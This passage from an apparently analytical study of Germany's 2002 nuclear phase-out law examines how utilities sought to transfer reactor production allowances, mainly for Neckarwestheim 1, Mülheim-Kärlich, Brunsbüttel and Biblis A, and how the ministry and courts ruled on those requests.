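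The head of EnBW's nuclear subsidiary, Hans-Josef Zimmer, insisted that the application concerned only the redistribution of volume "and not an overall extension in operating time". The transfer would not have allowed any extra electricity to be produced, but it would have increased the two reactors' combined operating time by about three years. People living nearby would have had two running reactors until 2017 instead of 2009, though the site would have stopped generating altogether about four years earlier.

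EnBW's main argument was that the two Neckarwestheim reactors worked best as a pair. They shared staff, so experience gained at one helped at the other, and the company could organise maintenance and buy spare parts for both together. If Neckarwestheim 1 closed in 2009, its neighbour would run alone for twelve years and probably be the last reactor in Germany, with fewer suppliers left to serve it. Closing both at the same time would also simplify dismantling. EnBW added that the plan would secure more than 400 jobs and help limit carbon dioxide emissions.

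Many people suspected a different motive. A year earlier, when Angela Merkel became chancellor, Modern Power Systems had described the concern that companies would move large volumes to old reactors and wait for a government that would abandon the phase-out. The next election was due in 2009. EnBW's chief executive, Utz Claassen, denied any "election tactics", but called in the same press release for a "modernisation" of the agreement to let reactors run longer. World Nuclear News' *EnBW could fight for its oldest reactor* later said that the company wanted to keep Neckarwestheim 1 going until after the election.

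The size of the request fits EnBW's stated reason better than an attempt to keep Neckarwestheim 1 open past the election. At its 2006 output, the reactor would have run until about June 2009, and the election was in September. Two or three TWh would have kept it running until then, and about eight would have given a new government a year to change the law. EnBW asked for 46.9 TWh, about the amount needed to make the two reactors close at the same time. If the law had stayed the same, the company would have given up more than four years of operation at its best reactor. EnBW may have wanted both outcomes, and the larger transfer would have served either purpose.

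In the end, EnBW did not need the transfer to keep Neckarwestheim 1 running past the election. The reactor generated only 4.71 TWh in 2007 and 3.79 TWh in 2008, and Bredberg and colleagues show that 6.46 TWh of its allowance was still unused at the end of 2008.

### The refusal

After waiting three months, EnBW sued the ministry in March 2007 in the higher administrative court in Mannheim for failing to decide. Enerzine (2007) reported that Sigmar Gabriel, a Social Democrat who had succeeded Trittin as environment minister, blamed the company for the delay. Gabriel wanted to compare the safety of the two reactors, and EnBW would not hand over the documents. The court suspended the case until the ministry had decided.

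The ministry refused consent on 12 June 2008. According to Strahlentelex (2008), a German newsletter on radiation, the ministry's reasons were that Neckarwestheim 1 had smaller safety reserves than Neckarwestheim 2 and that neither the electricity supply nor climate protection required the older reactor to run longer.

The finding on safety rested largely on the generations of reactor design. German companies built four generations of pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. Neckarwestheim 1 belonged to the second generation. Its construction began in 1972, before the 1973 dividing line for protection against a crashing military jet. Neckarwestheim 2 belonged to the fourth and newest generation, and its construction began in 1982, after new federal safety criteria in 1977.

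Since EnBW had supplied nothing, the ministry worked from its own supervision files and papers obtained from the state's environment ministry. EnBW had promised in its press release that the transfer would increase safety "in a sustainable way", because the two reactors would share experienced staff for longer. Comparing the two designs does not test this claim, since a reactor with thinner walls may still benefit from better staffing. But EnBW weakened its own position by never giving the ministry evidence of how large the benefit was. After the refusal, it maintained that its application was "legally acceptable, well founded and correct" and reserved the right to take further legal steps (EnBW 2008).

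### Krümmel to Brunsbüttel

In May 2007 Vattenfall asked to move 15 TWh from Krümmel, which started commercial operation in 1984, to Brunsbüttel, which started in 1977. Two months earlier, Brunsbüttel's operator had asked to move the same amount from the allowance of the unused reactor Mülheim-Kärlich. Vattenfall expected 15 TWh to keep Brunsbüttel running for another two and a half years, a yearly rate that matches the reactor's output in 2006.

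Brunsbüttel and Krümmel both stopped after incidents in the summer of 2007 and were still idle when Gabriel refused Vattenfall's request. He said Brunsbüttel had "even lower safety reserves" than Krümmel, according to Electricity Forum's *Germany blocks Vattenfall Brunsbuettel reactor plan*. The word "even" suggests that the minister also had doubts about Krümmel's safety, but for the comparison it was enough that Brunsbüttel was less safe. Gabriel also refused RWE's request to move volume from Emsland to Biblis A.

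The next table compares these requests with the one for Obrigheim. The figures in years assume annual output of 2.9 TWh for Obrigheim and 2006 output for each of the other reactors.

| Transfer | Volume | Years gained by the older reactor | Years lost by the newer reactor | Added reactor-years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neckarwestheim 2 to Obrigheim | 15 TWh | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | Not allowed |
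| Philippsburg 1 to Obrigheim | 5.5 TWh | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Allowed, 2002 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 to Neckarwestheim 1 | 46.9 TWh | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Refused, 2008 |
| Krümmel to Brunsbüttel | 15 TWh | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Refused |

Each of these transfers would have added reactor-years, because the older reactor was also the smaller one. The decisions differed because the government had changed how it made them. Two coalition parties settled the Obrigheim figure between them, whereas Gabriel's ministry applied a legal test, which the companies disputed from the start. Neither the number of reactor-years added nor the age of the reactors explains the decisions. The Brunsbüttel transfer would have added about as many reactor-years as the one the coalition allowed for Obrigheim, and Obrigheim was eight years older than Brunsbüttel and belonged to the first generation of pressurised-water reactors.

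### Did the companies have a right to consent?

The utilities had prepared for this argument before they applied. In March 2006 the lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl wrote an opinion for RWE and Vattenfall. In October Dieter Sellner and Gerald Hennenhöfer wrote one for the economics ministry, which was more sympathetic to the companies. The Act required that ministry's agreement too. Wieland replied for the environment ministry in 2007. His opinion sets out the other side's arguments with page references, but he was arguing against them and chose which to emphasise.

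They disagreed first about what kind of ban the Act contained. German administrative law distinguishes between preventive and repressive bans. Under a preventive ban, such as the rule that nobody may build a house without a permit, the state only wants to check the project beforehand, and an applicant who meets the conditions has a right to approval. Under a repressive ban, the state generally wants to prevent the activity, but the authority may make exceptions in unusual cases.

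Ossenbühl, Sellner and Hennenhöfer saw the consent rule as a preventive ban. EnBW took the same view when it announced that the ministry "has to approve" its application. Wieland saw the rule as a repressive ban, under which a company could demand only that the ministry use its discretion properly, without ignoring relevant facts or relying on irrelevant ones.

The Act permits a new-to-old transfer "if" the ministry has consented, wording that is compatible with either view. Wieland relied heavily on the official reasons for the bill, which, apart from the drafters' slip over "old to new", describe new-to-old transfers as excluded in principle.

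He also had unexpected support from Goll, who had acknowledged in 2002 that the law provided for transfers like the one to Obrigheim "as an exception rather than the rule". The industry association Deutsches Atomforum had also confirmed in July 2001 that the draft law matched the content and spirit of the agreement. According to Wieland, the companies did not object at that stage to the statement that commercial improvements must not come at the expense of safety.

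Another problem with the preventive reading is that a right to approval makes sense only if the applicant knows which conditions to meet, and the Act listed none. If, as Ossenbühl argued, the transfer only had to make commercial sense, the ministry's consent would have been a formality, because the owner was the best judge of that and would not have applied otherwise.

Wieland argued that the law lacked criteria because parliament could not foresee every unusual case and left those cases to a politically accountable ministry. He pointed out that the Constitutional Court had accepted broad discretion in nuclear licensing because knowledge about safety keeps changing. His explanation is reasonable, but without criteria a company had to guess what would persuade the ministry.

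### Could the ministry compare two licensed reactors?

The companies' lawyers had a stronger argument about safety. They argued that a reactor either met the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act or did not. If the supervisory authority had found nothing wrong with Neckarwestheim 1, the reactor was legally safe, and the ministry could not treat it as less safe than another that also met the requirements. Ossenbühl added that the operating licence still counted as confirmation that the reactor was safe. *Rechtsfragen der Elektrizitätsmengenübertragung nach § 7 Abs. 1b Satz 2 Atomgesetz* (Mann 2009), a book on the consent rule, likewise concluded that the Act recognised no legally relevant degrees of safety.

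Wieland answered that the licence did not settle the question, because under the 2002 Act a reactor lost the right to generate electricity once it had used up its volume. Parliament had accepted the risk of each reactor only for as long as its allowance lasted. A company that wanted more volume for an old reactor was asking the state to accept that risk for longer, and the state could then ask whether the risk was greater than at the reactor giving up the volume. This seems right, because supervisors decide whether a reactor may run today, and a reactor that passes that test can still be riskier than another that could generate the same electricity.

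The companies' lawyers also objected that the federal ministry was interfering in the states' supervision of reactors. Wieland replied that the Act had given the ministry a separate decision with a separate standard. Parliament seems unlikely to have given that decision to the ministry responsible for reactor safety if safety was irrelevant. Mann explained the consent rule as a relic of the monitoring group in the 2000 agreement, where the companies and the government would have decided together. That explains why several government offices had a say, but it does not show that the environment ministry had to leave safety out of its decision.

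The lawyers' best evidence was the exception for closures, which let an owner move a closed reactor's volume to an older one without consent or any safety comparison. They asked why parliament had allowed this if it thought running older reactors for longer was dangerous.

Wieland answered that closing a reactor always improves safety, and that no sensible owner would give up a modern reactor merely to avoid an examination. The Neckarwestheim figures support the second argument better than the first. Had EnBW closed Neckarwestheim 2 at the end of 2006, it could have moved all 162.63 TWh to Neckarwestheim 1 without needing permission. That volume would have run Neckarwestheim 2, the newest reactor in Germany, for 15 years, but it would have kept Neckarwestheim 1, one of the oldest, running for another 26, compared with the 7.6 years that the ministry refused. This would not obviously have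 been safer, even with only one of the two reactors running. But it would have made no commercial sense, so parliament had little reason to worry about it. The exception shows that the Act's rule for protecting safety was rough and had gaps, but it does not show that safety played no part.

Wieland's view of the comparison's outcome went further than the argument required. He held that safety had absolute priority, so the ministry had to refuse consent if the older reactor was less safe. It could consider the company's commercial interests and the electricity supply only if the older reactor passed the comparison. He also held that the law presumed the newer reactor was safer, so a company that wanted an exception had to explain in detail why this was wrong in its case. If it did not, the ministry could refuse without further examination.

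Under this test, few companies could expect to succeed. Wieland mentioned that a company might if its two reactors had started within weeks or months of each other, or if the older one had undergone major upgrades after an accident while the newer one had hardly changed. The two Neckarwestheim reactors started more than twelve years apart, and Krümmel and Brunsbüttel started seven years apart. The ministry could also choose whether to measure safety by checking designs against fixed requirements or by estimating the probability of accidents, and the two methods might rank the same two reactors differently.

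The companies hurt their chances by refusing the safety comparison altogether. The refusal fit their legal position, since handing over safety documents might have looked like an admission that safety was relevant. But if a court sided with Wieland, they would have no evidence on file to rebut the presumption.

Obrigheim is hard to reconcile with Wieland's strict version. The government had allowed volume to go to a first-generation reactor after a bargain between two parties, and the reasons they gave in public concerned Schröder's promise and the date of the next election. In 2002, Wieland's test would have required EnBW to show that Obrigheim was no less safe than Philippsburg 1. Goll claimed only that upgrades had dealt with the effects of age, which is much weaker. One political compromise does not settle what a statute means, and the ministry was free to apply the law more carefully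 later. Still, the first government to use the consent rule evidently did not regard it as a ban that only a safety comparison could lift.

The most convincing reading lies between the two positions. The ministry was allowed to compare the reactors' safety and give it great weight, but it could also weigh a small safety disadvantage against other public interests. Even on that reading, the refusal for Neckarwestheim 1 was defensible, because EnBW wanted almost eight more years for a reactor two design generations older than its neighbour and offered no evidence on safety.

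The highest administrative court ruled against the operators of Biblis A and Brunsbüttel on 26 March 2009, but it did not resolve this dispute. The case depended on the narrower question of which reactors could receive Mülheim-Kärlich's volume, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

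## Mülheim-Kärlich: an allowance for a reactor that was not running

Mülheim-Kärlich, RWE's reactor near Koblenz in Rhineland-Palatinate, had no valid permit and had produced no electricity since 1988. The 2002 Act still gave it an allowance of 107.25 TWh, which settled a lawsuit. Every other allowance in the Act limited a reactor that its owner was entitled to run.

### Two annulled permits

Germany licensed its large reactors in stages, and the later stages depended on the first partial permit. RWE got this permit for Mülheim-Kärlich in 1975 and finished the reactor in 1986. The reactor ran for almost two years on trial and then for 100 days in regular operation. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, annulled the first partial permit, and the reactor stopped.

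The licensing authority issued a new first permit in 1990. In November 1995 the higher administrative court in Koblenz ruled that this permit was also unlawful, because the authority had not properly investigated whether the design could withstand earthquakes. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the ruling in 1998.

RWE had meanwhile sued Rhineland-Palatinate for damages over the faulty 1975 permit it had relied on to build the plant. According to Wieland, the company won a partial victory in 1997 at the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, which sent the case back to a lower court in Koblenz. When the phase-out talks reached their final stage, the state therefore still faced the damages claim, and RWE had a finished reactor that it might never be allowed to restart.

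### What each side settled

The agreement of June 2000 dealt with both problems. RWE would withdraw its permit application and its suit against Rhineland-Palatinate. In return, it could transfer a production allowance of 107.25 TWh to other reactors. The federal government and the companies agreed that this settled all claims over the licensing procedure and the time the reactor had stood idle.

RWE gave up a particular claim in return for the right to produce a stated amount of electricity. This was much firmer than the agreement's general clause on compensation, which Wieland did not read as a waiver. It is the closest the phase-out came to compensating an owner with production rights instead of money.

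RWE also fulfilled its part of the agreement ten months before the Act gave it a legal right to the volume. On 21 June 2001, ten days after the signing, it withdrew what remained of its December 1972 permit application and asked the state ministry to close the proceedings permanently.

Rhineland-Palatinate, the defendant in the lawsuit, did not sign the agreement. The federal government removed a financial risk from the state's budget without spending its own money, because what it gave in return was an allowance to generate extra electricity at other reactors.

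*Rechtliche Bewertung des RWE-Antrags zur Laufzeitverlängerung für Biblis A*, a legal briefing from the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), puts the additional profit from running a 1,000-megawatt reactor for one more year at €300 million. Such a reactor generates about 8 TWh a year, so the 107.25 TWh credit would be worth roughly €4 billion. The profit figure dates from 2006 and comes from a book published by the Greens' political foundation, so it may be somewhat high. In 2000, with electricity prices falling, RWE would probably have expected less, and it would have had to wait years for most of the money.

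The agreement does not explain how the negotiators arrived at 107.25 TWh. Brokdorf, Isar 2 and Emsland, which started at about the same time as Mülheim-Kärlich, each received between 218 and 231 TWh, a little over twice RWE's credit. The figure may have been a compromise between treating the reactor as securely permitted and treating it as worthless.

### Why the credit added to total output

Unlike an ordinary transfer, this credit raised the total, adding 4.3 per cent to the volumes for the 19 reactors in operation.

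The settlement seems unlikely to have reduced the expected total, even though Mülheim-Kärlich might have generated electricity itself if RWE had eventually obtained a valid permit. Suppose the reactor would then have received an allowance of some 226 TWh, similar to those of Brokdorf, Isar 2 and Emsland. The settlement would have reduced the expected total only if the chance of a valid permit was above 47 per cent, which seems too optimistic after two annulments in ten years.

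Wieland acknowledges that nobody knew whether the reactor would ever run again, so it might never have added to the overall danger from nuclear power. The government accepted some additional danger elsewhere to end the litigation, and tried to limit it by restricting where RWE could use the volume.

### The seven permitted reactors

In 2000 the parties agreed that the volume would go to "Emsland or other newer plants", to Gundremmingen B and C and, up to 20 per cent, to Biblis B. The Act replaced "other newer plants" with three specific reactors, so a footnote to its table of volumes lists seven eligible reactors.

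The last column shows how long the largest permitted transfer would last at the yearly output used to set each reactor's own allowance.

| Permitted recipient | Start of commercial operation | Controlled by RWE | Largest transfer | Years it would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 15 April 1989 | No | 107.25 TWh | 9.7 |
| Emsland | 20 June 1988 | Yes | 107.25 TWh | 9.5 |
| Isar 2 | 9 April 1988 | No | 107.25 TWh | 9.4 |
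| Brokdorf | 22 December 1986 | No | 107.25 TWh | 9.3 |
| Gundremmingen C | 18 January 1985 | Yes | 107.25 TWh | 10.9 |
| Gundremmingen B | 19 July 1984 | Yes | 107.25 TWh | 11.0 |
| Biblis B | 31 January 1977 | Yes | 21.45 TWh | 2.4 |

The first four were the youngest reactors in Germany. The other three were older but belonged wholly or mostly to RWE. Wieland explains that the government wanted the electricity to come from newer reactors, while RWE wanted to use part of it at its own power stations. This fits the list better than age alone, because Grohnde and Philippsburg 2 are missing from it even though they were newer than the two Gundremmingen reactors.

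### Requests for Biblis A and Brunsbüttel

On 25 September 2006 RWE asked the environment ministry for consent to use 30 TWh of the credit at Biblis A, its oldest reactor, or failing that, to transfer the same amount there from Emsland. On the profit estimate above, 30 TWh was worth about €1.1 billion. On 6 March 2007 Vattenfall's Brunsbüttel company asked for 15 TWh of the credit for its reactor. Neither Biblis A nor Brunsbüttel was among the seven reactors.

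Sigmar Gabriel, the environment minister, had already turned RWE down when the Brunsbüttel company applied (World Nuclear News, *German minister's "no" to Biblis A extension*, 2007). He said that nuclear law did not allow electricity to move from Mülheim-Kärlich to Biblis A and that the request contradicted the agreement the utilities had signed (NS Energy, *RWE's application to extend life of nuclear plant blocked*). If he was right, the ministry had no discretion and, unlike when EnBW applied for Neckarwestheim 1, did not need to compare the safety of two reactors.

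The companies' lawyers thought the footnote listed only the reactors that could receive the volume without the ministry's consent, and that RWE could use it at any other reactor if the ministry agreed. Ossenbühl argued this in his opinion for the two companies, as did Leidinger in a law journal in 2006. Most legal authors who had written on the question thought the list was complete, and Wieland agreed.

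### The wording

Paragraph 1d of section 7, the special rule for Mülheim-Kärlich, applies the general transfer rules, including the rule on consent, to this volume. It adds that the volume in column 2 of Annex 3 may be produced "only after transfer to the nuclear power plants listed there".

Much of the dispute was about the word "there". Leidinger and Ossenbühl took it to mean all of Annex 3, which names every reactor in the phase-out. On this reading, the sentence made clear that nobody could generate the electricity at Mülheim-Kärlich itself, but did not rule out any other reactor. Wieland took "there" to mean the entry for Mülheim-Kärlich's volume, whose footnote names the seven reactors.

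Wieland's reading fits the text better. The sentence refers to column 2, which contains volumes, while the reactors' names are in column 1. The only names connected with column 2 are those in the footnote. Parliament also had little reason to forbid generation at a reactor that had no permit and whose owner had just withdrawn its application for one.

But Wieland's reading makes the reference to the consent rule hard to explain. If the seven reactors need no consent and no others are allowed, there seems to be nothing for the ministry to consent to. DUH avoided this problem by asserting that Mülheim-Kärlich is governed by paragraph 1d, not by the consent rule in paragraph 1b. That is incomplete, because paragraph 1d expressly applies the first three sentences of paragraph 1b, the second of which is the consent rule.

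Even commentators who considered the list complete disagreed about whether transfers to the reactors on it could need consent. Some of the seven were older than Mülheim-Kärlich, so a transfer to them might count as one from a newer reactor to an older one and need consent. Posser, in a commentary on the Act, suggested that the exception for closed reactors applied, which would make consent unnecessary. Rebentisch replied that the exception did not fit a reactor that had never begun unrestricted operation and no longer had a permit on which to base a decommissioning application.

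Wieland concluded that the ministry could not refuse a transfer to a listed reactor and RWE could not choose an unlisted one, because either would have changed the terms of the settlement. This reading gives the reference to consent almost no effect, but it has the merit of binding both sides. Under the companies' reading, RWE would have had seven guaranteed recipients and could also have asked for others.

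### The drafting history

The companies' lawyers had a better argument from the agreement of 2000, which allowed RWE to transfer the volume "in accordance with" the general transfer clause. Under that clause, the monitoring group could approve a transfer from a newer reactor to an older one. Ossenbühl and Leidinger concluded that the negotiators had given this approval in advance for the reactors they named, and that RWE could still seek it later for any other reactor.

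The German text gives this some support. The general clause requires *Einvernehmen*, or mutual agreement, for a transfer from a newer reactor to an older one, and the Mülheim-Kärlich clause states that *Einvernehmen* exists on the named recipients. But the negotiators used the same word for their shared expectation that volume would flow to more profitable reactors, so it may not mean formal approval here. They also agreed that "this volume" would go to the named reactors, which most naturally means all 107.25 TWh. A transfer to Neckarwestheim 2 also needed no advance approval, because that reactor was newer, having started commercial operation after the court stopped Mülheim-Kärlich.

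In the official reasons for the bill, the drafters wrote that the special rule carried out the agreement on Mülheim-Kärlich, "including the restrictions on the possibilities for transfer". Both sides cited this sentence in support of their position. Leidinger and Ossenbühl argued that requiring consent was itself a restriction, because Mülheim-Kärlich had closed for good and, without a special rule, the exception for closed reactors would have let RWE transfer the volume anywhere without consent.

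Wieland answered that the drafters were clearly describing limits on which reactors could receive the volume, and that neither paragraph 1d nor the footnote requires consent. He also cited the environment ministry's glossary, issued soon after the talks, which described a credit for transfer to "certain other plants". The glossary came from one party to the agreement, but it is better evidence than anything the ministry said after RWE applied, because it predated the dispute by six years.

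### Property rights

Leidinger's last argument was that the state would infringe the owners' basic rights under the constitution if it forbade an economically sensible transfer merely because a footnote left out the receiving reactor. Wieland replied that the volume rules did not restrict those rights and that refusing a transfer only withheld a benefit.

Wieland put this too strongly, since the Constitutional Court later gave the volumes some constitutional protection. But that protection did not give RWE a right to use the credit at Biblis A. The credit existed only because of the settlement, in which RWE had also accepted the limits on its use. RWE also had four reactors on the list, three of them without a cap. As long as the law contained no closing dates, RWE could expect to use the whole amount there eventually.

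The closing dates of 2011 changed this. The Bundesumweltministerium later counted Mülheim-Kärlich among the three reactors whose 2002 volumes the law had partly stranded.

### The rulings of 2008 and 2009

The companies lost in every court. In January 2008 the court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected the transfer to Brunsbüttel, and in February the court in Kassel rejected the one to Biblis A, as DW's *Power Struggle* (2008) reported. According to DW, the environment ministry's reason was that any transfer of one reactor's unused capacity to another conflicted with the phase-out. That cannot be the full reason, because the Act expressly allowed such transfers.

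RWE announced an appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, which had twice ruled against Mülheim-Kärlich's permits. On 26 March 2009 the court upheld the lower courts' decisions and rejected the operators' complaints, according to WISE's *German court forbids longer running times older nukes*. The court held that the remaining volume could go only to the seven listed reactors, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The list was complete, and ministerial consent could not add a reactor to it.

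The magazine described the seven as "younger" reactors, and all of them are younger than Biblis A. But Biblis B started nine days before Brunsbüttel, so the settlement let RWE use part of the credit at a reactor slightly older than Brunsbüttel, where Vattenfall could use none of it. That difference is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. The list makes more sense as part of a bargain with RWE, which is how Wieland read it.

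The nine days also opened a possible way around the list.

### Passing the volume through Biblis B

In June 2006, three months before RWE applied, the Financial Times Deutschland reported that the utilities were discussing a "chain" or "ring" exchange. RWE would move part of the Mülheim-Kärlich volume to Biblis B and then pass it on to Vattenfall for Brunsbüttel. The aim was to keep both reactors running past the next federal election.

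On paper, neither step needed the minister's approval. The first was allowed because Biblis B was on the list and could receive up to 21.45 TWh. The second, from Biblis B to the slightly newer Brunsbüttel, required only a notice. The other six listed reactors could not pass allowance to Brunsbüttel without approval, because they were all newer than Brunsbüttel. All seven were newer than Biblis A, so no chain of transfers could reach it without approval.

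The Act did not mention onward transfers. Böwing, another legal author, concluded that they were allowed and that each transfer should be judged only by the reactor making it, not by the reactor the volume originally came from. Wieland thought this would defeat the purpose of the rules. The conditions for a transfer depended on the age and status of the reactor giving up the volume. If the original reactor no longer counted after the first transfer, a company could avoid any condition by passing the volume through another reactor.

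He found support in the wording. Paragraph 1b allows owners to transfer volumes "under Annex 3 column 2", and the annex assigns each reactor only one such volume, which does not include anything the reactor receives later. Paragraph 1d is even stricter for Mülheim-Kärlich, because only the listed recipient reactors may produce the electricity.

Biblis B could still give away its own original volume, so somebody had to decide whether a given terawatt-hour was its own or had come from Mülheim-Kärlich. Wieland rejected borrowing the civil-law rules for mixed goods such as grain, heating oil or wine. Since the volumes served to limit how long a reactor could run, he proposed that a reactor would use its own volume first and could pass on only what was left of it.

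> volume a reactor can pass on = its original allowance − electricity generated since 1 January 2000

Suppose Biblis B had generated 71.46 of its original 81.46 TWh and then received the full 21.45 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich. It could generate another 31.45 TWh, but under Wieland's rule it could pass on no more than 10. Once it had generated 81.46 TWh, it could pass on nothing, however much of the Mülheim-Kärlich credit was left. At about 9 TWh a year, it would reach that point in just over a year.

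The rule limits the detour but does not prevent it entirely. RWE could transfer Biblis B's last 10 TWh to Brunsbüttel and keep Biblis B running on the 21.45 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich. Both reactors would then have the same allowances as if RWE had transferred 10 TWh of the credit directly to Brunsbüttel and 11.45 TWh to Biblis B. Wieland's test permits this because its only condition is that Biblis B would have had the 10 TWh without the credit. To prevent it, parliament would have had to bar any reactor that received Mülheim-Kärlich volume from giving away its own.

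Brunsbüttel's operator asked for a direct transfer instead. RWE had a commercial reason to prefer this, since the 20 per cent limit applied to everything Biblis B received. Passing 15 TWh through Biblis B would have left RWE only 6.45 TWh of additional volume there, enough for less than nine months. If the courts had allowed a direct transfer, the full 21.45 TWh would have remained available for Biblis B.

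## Biblis A: stretching an allowance until the law changed

In 2007, RWE's reactor Biblis A was due to close in 2008. It was still running in December 2010, when a new law gave it enough allowance for another eight years. The courts had refused to let RWE transfer allowance to it from Mülheim-Kärlich, and the environment minister had refused a transfer from Emsland. The reactor lasted because it used its own allowance slowly and RWE then bought a little more from E.ON, both of which the rules permitted.

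### How Biblis A used its 62 TWh

The allowance of 62 TWh was enough for 8.7 TWh a year until February 2007, when the reactor would have completed 32 years of commercial operation. The annual figures below come from *BIBLIS-A*, a page in the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database. From 2006 onwards, the figures for the remaining allowance follow the official German count, which differs by 0.02 TWh.

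| Year | Output (TWh) | Share of the year on line | Volume left at year's end (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5.9 | 63% | 56.1 |
| 2001 | 9.5 | 95% | 46.6 |
| 2002 | 6.2 | 68% | 40.4 |
| 2003 | 2.7 | 27% | 37.7 |
| 2004 | 9.6 | 96% | 28.0 |
| 2005 | 7.4 | 74% | 20.7 |
| 2006 | 7.0 | 71% | 13.7 |
| 2007 | 0 | 0% | 13.7 |
| 2008 | 8.5 | 89% | 5.2 |
| 2009 | 1.0 | 16% | 4.2 |
| 2010 | 4.7 | 70% | 4.3, after buying 4.8 |

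From 2000 to 2006 Biblis A averaged 6.9 TWh a year and exceeded 8.7 TWh only twice. It had also had long outages in the 1990s, and was on line for 30 per cent of 1995 and 40 per cent of 1996. Those two years didn't affect its allowance, which was based on only the best five years of the decade.

According to the agency's figures, Biblis A averaged 8.20 TWh a year in its five best years and 6.64 TWh a year over all ten. With the ten-year average, the same formula would have given the reactor about 50 TWh instead of 62, and it would have had less than 2 TWh left at the end of 2006.

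### A lighter upgrade in return for no transfers

In March 1991 Hesse's nuclear regulator ordered safety upgrades at Biblis A, some of which were still unfinished in 2000. How much it made sense to spend on them depended on how much longer the reactor would run, which the transfer rules left open. RWE could have argued for modest upgrades because the reactor had only 62 TWh left to generate, and then transferred more allowance to it later.

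The Bundesumweltministerium addressed this in its declaration to RWE, annexed to the 2000 agreement. It asked RWE to give up transfers to Biblis A and to fix the amount of electricity the reactor would still generate. In return, there would be a decision within three months on an upgrade programme that kept the reactor safe and was proportionate to its remaining use. The 1991 orders would be changed to match.

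RWE most likely never waived its right to transfer production volume. It applied for a transfer in 2006, and in 2010 it moved volume to Biblis A with a simple notice, which the authority entered in its register. A waiver would have given the environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, an easy reason to refuse the 2006 application, but the reasons the press reported concerned the list of permitted recipients and the reactors' safety. Since the declaration was only a political statement, RWE lost no legal right by letting the offer lapse.

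### The request for volume from Emsland

In March 2007, Gabriel rejected the transfer of allowance from Mülheim-Kärlich but left open RWE's second choice, a transfer of 30 TWh from Emsland. Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rejects capacity switch* reported that the Emsland transfer would have kept Biblis A running until 2011, three years longer than expected. Biblis B next door could already run until 2011, according to World Nuclear News, so both reactors would have closed at about the same time.

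EnBW had made a similar case for its two reactors at Neckarwestheim, but its transfer would have added more than three years of reactor operation. RWE's transfer would have added only about four months, because Biblis A was almost as large as Emsland. At full load, 30 TWh lasts 2.9 years at Biblis A and 2.6 years at Emsland.

The remaining issue was safety. Biblis A belonged to the second generation of German pressurised-water reactors and Emsland to the fourth. According to Enerzine, consent required the two reactors to be equally safe, and RWE supplied its documents for the comparison late. RWE still did more than EnBW, which had supplied none, but it faced the same gap of two design generations that had counted against Neckarwestheim 1.

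Gabriel refused this request too. *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2009* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) records that the ministry also turned down the requests for Neckarwestheim 1 and Brunsbüttel, and that all of these requests led to lawsuits. RWE's case over Emsland was still pending in early 2010.

### The outages of 2007 and 2009

Biblis A was offline throughout 2007. World Nuclear News reported that both Biblis reactors were undergoing repairs to their seismic supports, which hold equipment in place during an earthquake. Biblis A started generating again on 9 February 2008, according to *Kernkraftwerke in Deutschland* (2009), an operating report from the nuclear industry journal atw.

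At the beginning of 2007 the reactor had 13.7 TWh left. At 8.7 TWh a year, it would have run out by the end of July 2008. The repairs delayed this until about September 2009, the month of the next federal election.

The delay suited RWE, but the repairs look genuine. Biblis B generated only 0.9 TWh in 2007, although RWE had no need to save volume there because it could add more from the Mülheim-Kärlich credit without approval. After the restart, Biblis A ran mostly at full load and used 8.5 of its 13.7 TWh in under eleven months. If RWE had been determined to make that volume last until the election, it would have run the reactor less, although it could still hope to win more volume in court.

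At the end of February 2009 RWE shut the reactor again, this time for about a year. It had 4.2 TWh of its allowance left, which at full load would have lasted until late July, two months before the election.

Here, too, RWE had technical reasons. Upgrades recommended by the periodic safety review had already been announced in the atw report for the next scheduled overhaul. Biblis B was also off the grid for nine months of the same year. Bredberg and colleagues list four permits that Biblis A received in 2009. The last, dated 22 December, allowed strainers with a two-millimetre mesh instead of three in the emergency cooling system, so RWE could not have finished that part of the work any earlier. Biblis B already had the corresponding permits by the end of August.

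Spending a year upgrading a reactor that could then run for only five months at full load made much more sense if RWE expected further volume, whether from its lawsuit over Emsland or from a new government. The 2009 outage was probably both necessary and convenient for RWE. A year later, World Nuclear News' *RWE protects nuclear plant from early shutdown* counted lengthy upgrades among the ways RWE had stretched the allowance.

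### Running at part load

The election brought the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats to power. In their coalition agreement of October 2009, they described nuclear power as a bridging technology and said they were ready to extend the reactors' lives. They did not settle how long the extensions would be, but promised an energy plan by October 2010.

Biblis A restarted in early 2010, but its allowance would not have lasted that long at full load. A week later Gerd Jäger, the head of nuclear plants at RWE's generation company, told Reuters that RWE would cut the reactor to between 40 and 50 per cent of full load. In the interview, reproduced in the Electricity Forum's *RWE to cut Biblis A nuclear plant load*, he said that RWE did not want "to create hard facts by making plants exhaust their quota". EnBW had announced a month earlier that it was also reducing the load at Neckarwestheim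 1, to make its allowance last from the spring into the autumn.

The arithmetic is simple:

> time left = volume left ÷ (net capacity × load)

At the end of 2009, Biblis A had 4,196 gigawatt-hours left and a net capacity of 1,167 megawatts. Neckarwestheim 1 had 2,099 gigawatt-hours left and a net capacity of 785 megawatts.

| Load | Biblis A | Neckarwestheim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 days | 111 days |
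| 50% | 300 days | 223 days |
| 40% | 375 days | 279 days |

Jäger spoke of six months at full load, a slight overestimate, and of another year at reduced load, which fits the lower end of the range. At Neckarwestheim 1, running at full load from 1 January would have used up the volume by late April, and running at 40 per cent would have made it last until early October.

Running Biblis A at part load produced no extra electricity. RWE sold the same amount over a longer period and paid for staff and upkeep throughout. If it had expected the Act to stay as it was, it would have done better to run the reactor at full load for five months and then close it. Cutting the load was worth the cost only because a reactor that used up its volume lost its right to operate, and so might miss the extension.

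In 2010, the companies said publicly that they were waiting for the government. It is less clear whether they were already doing so before the election, when they still denied it.

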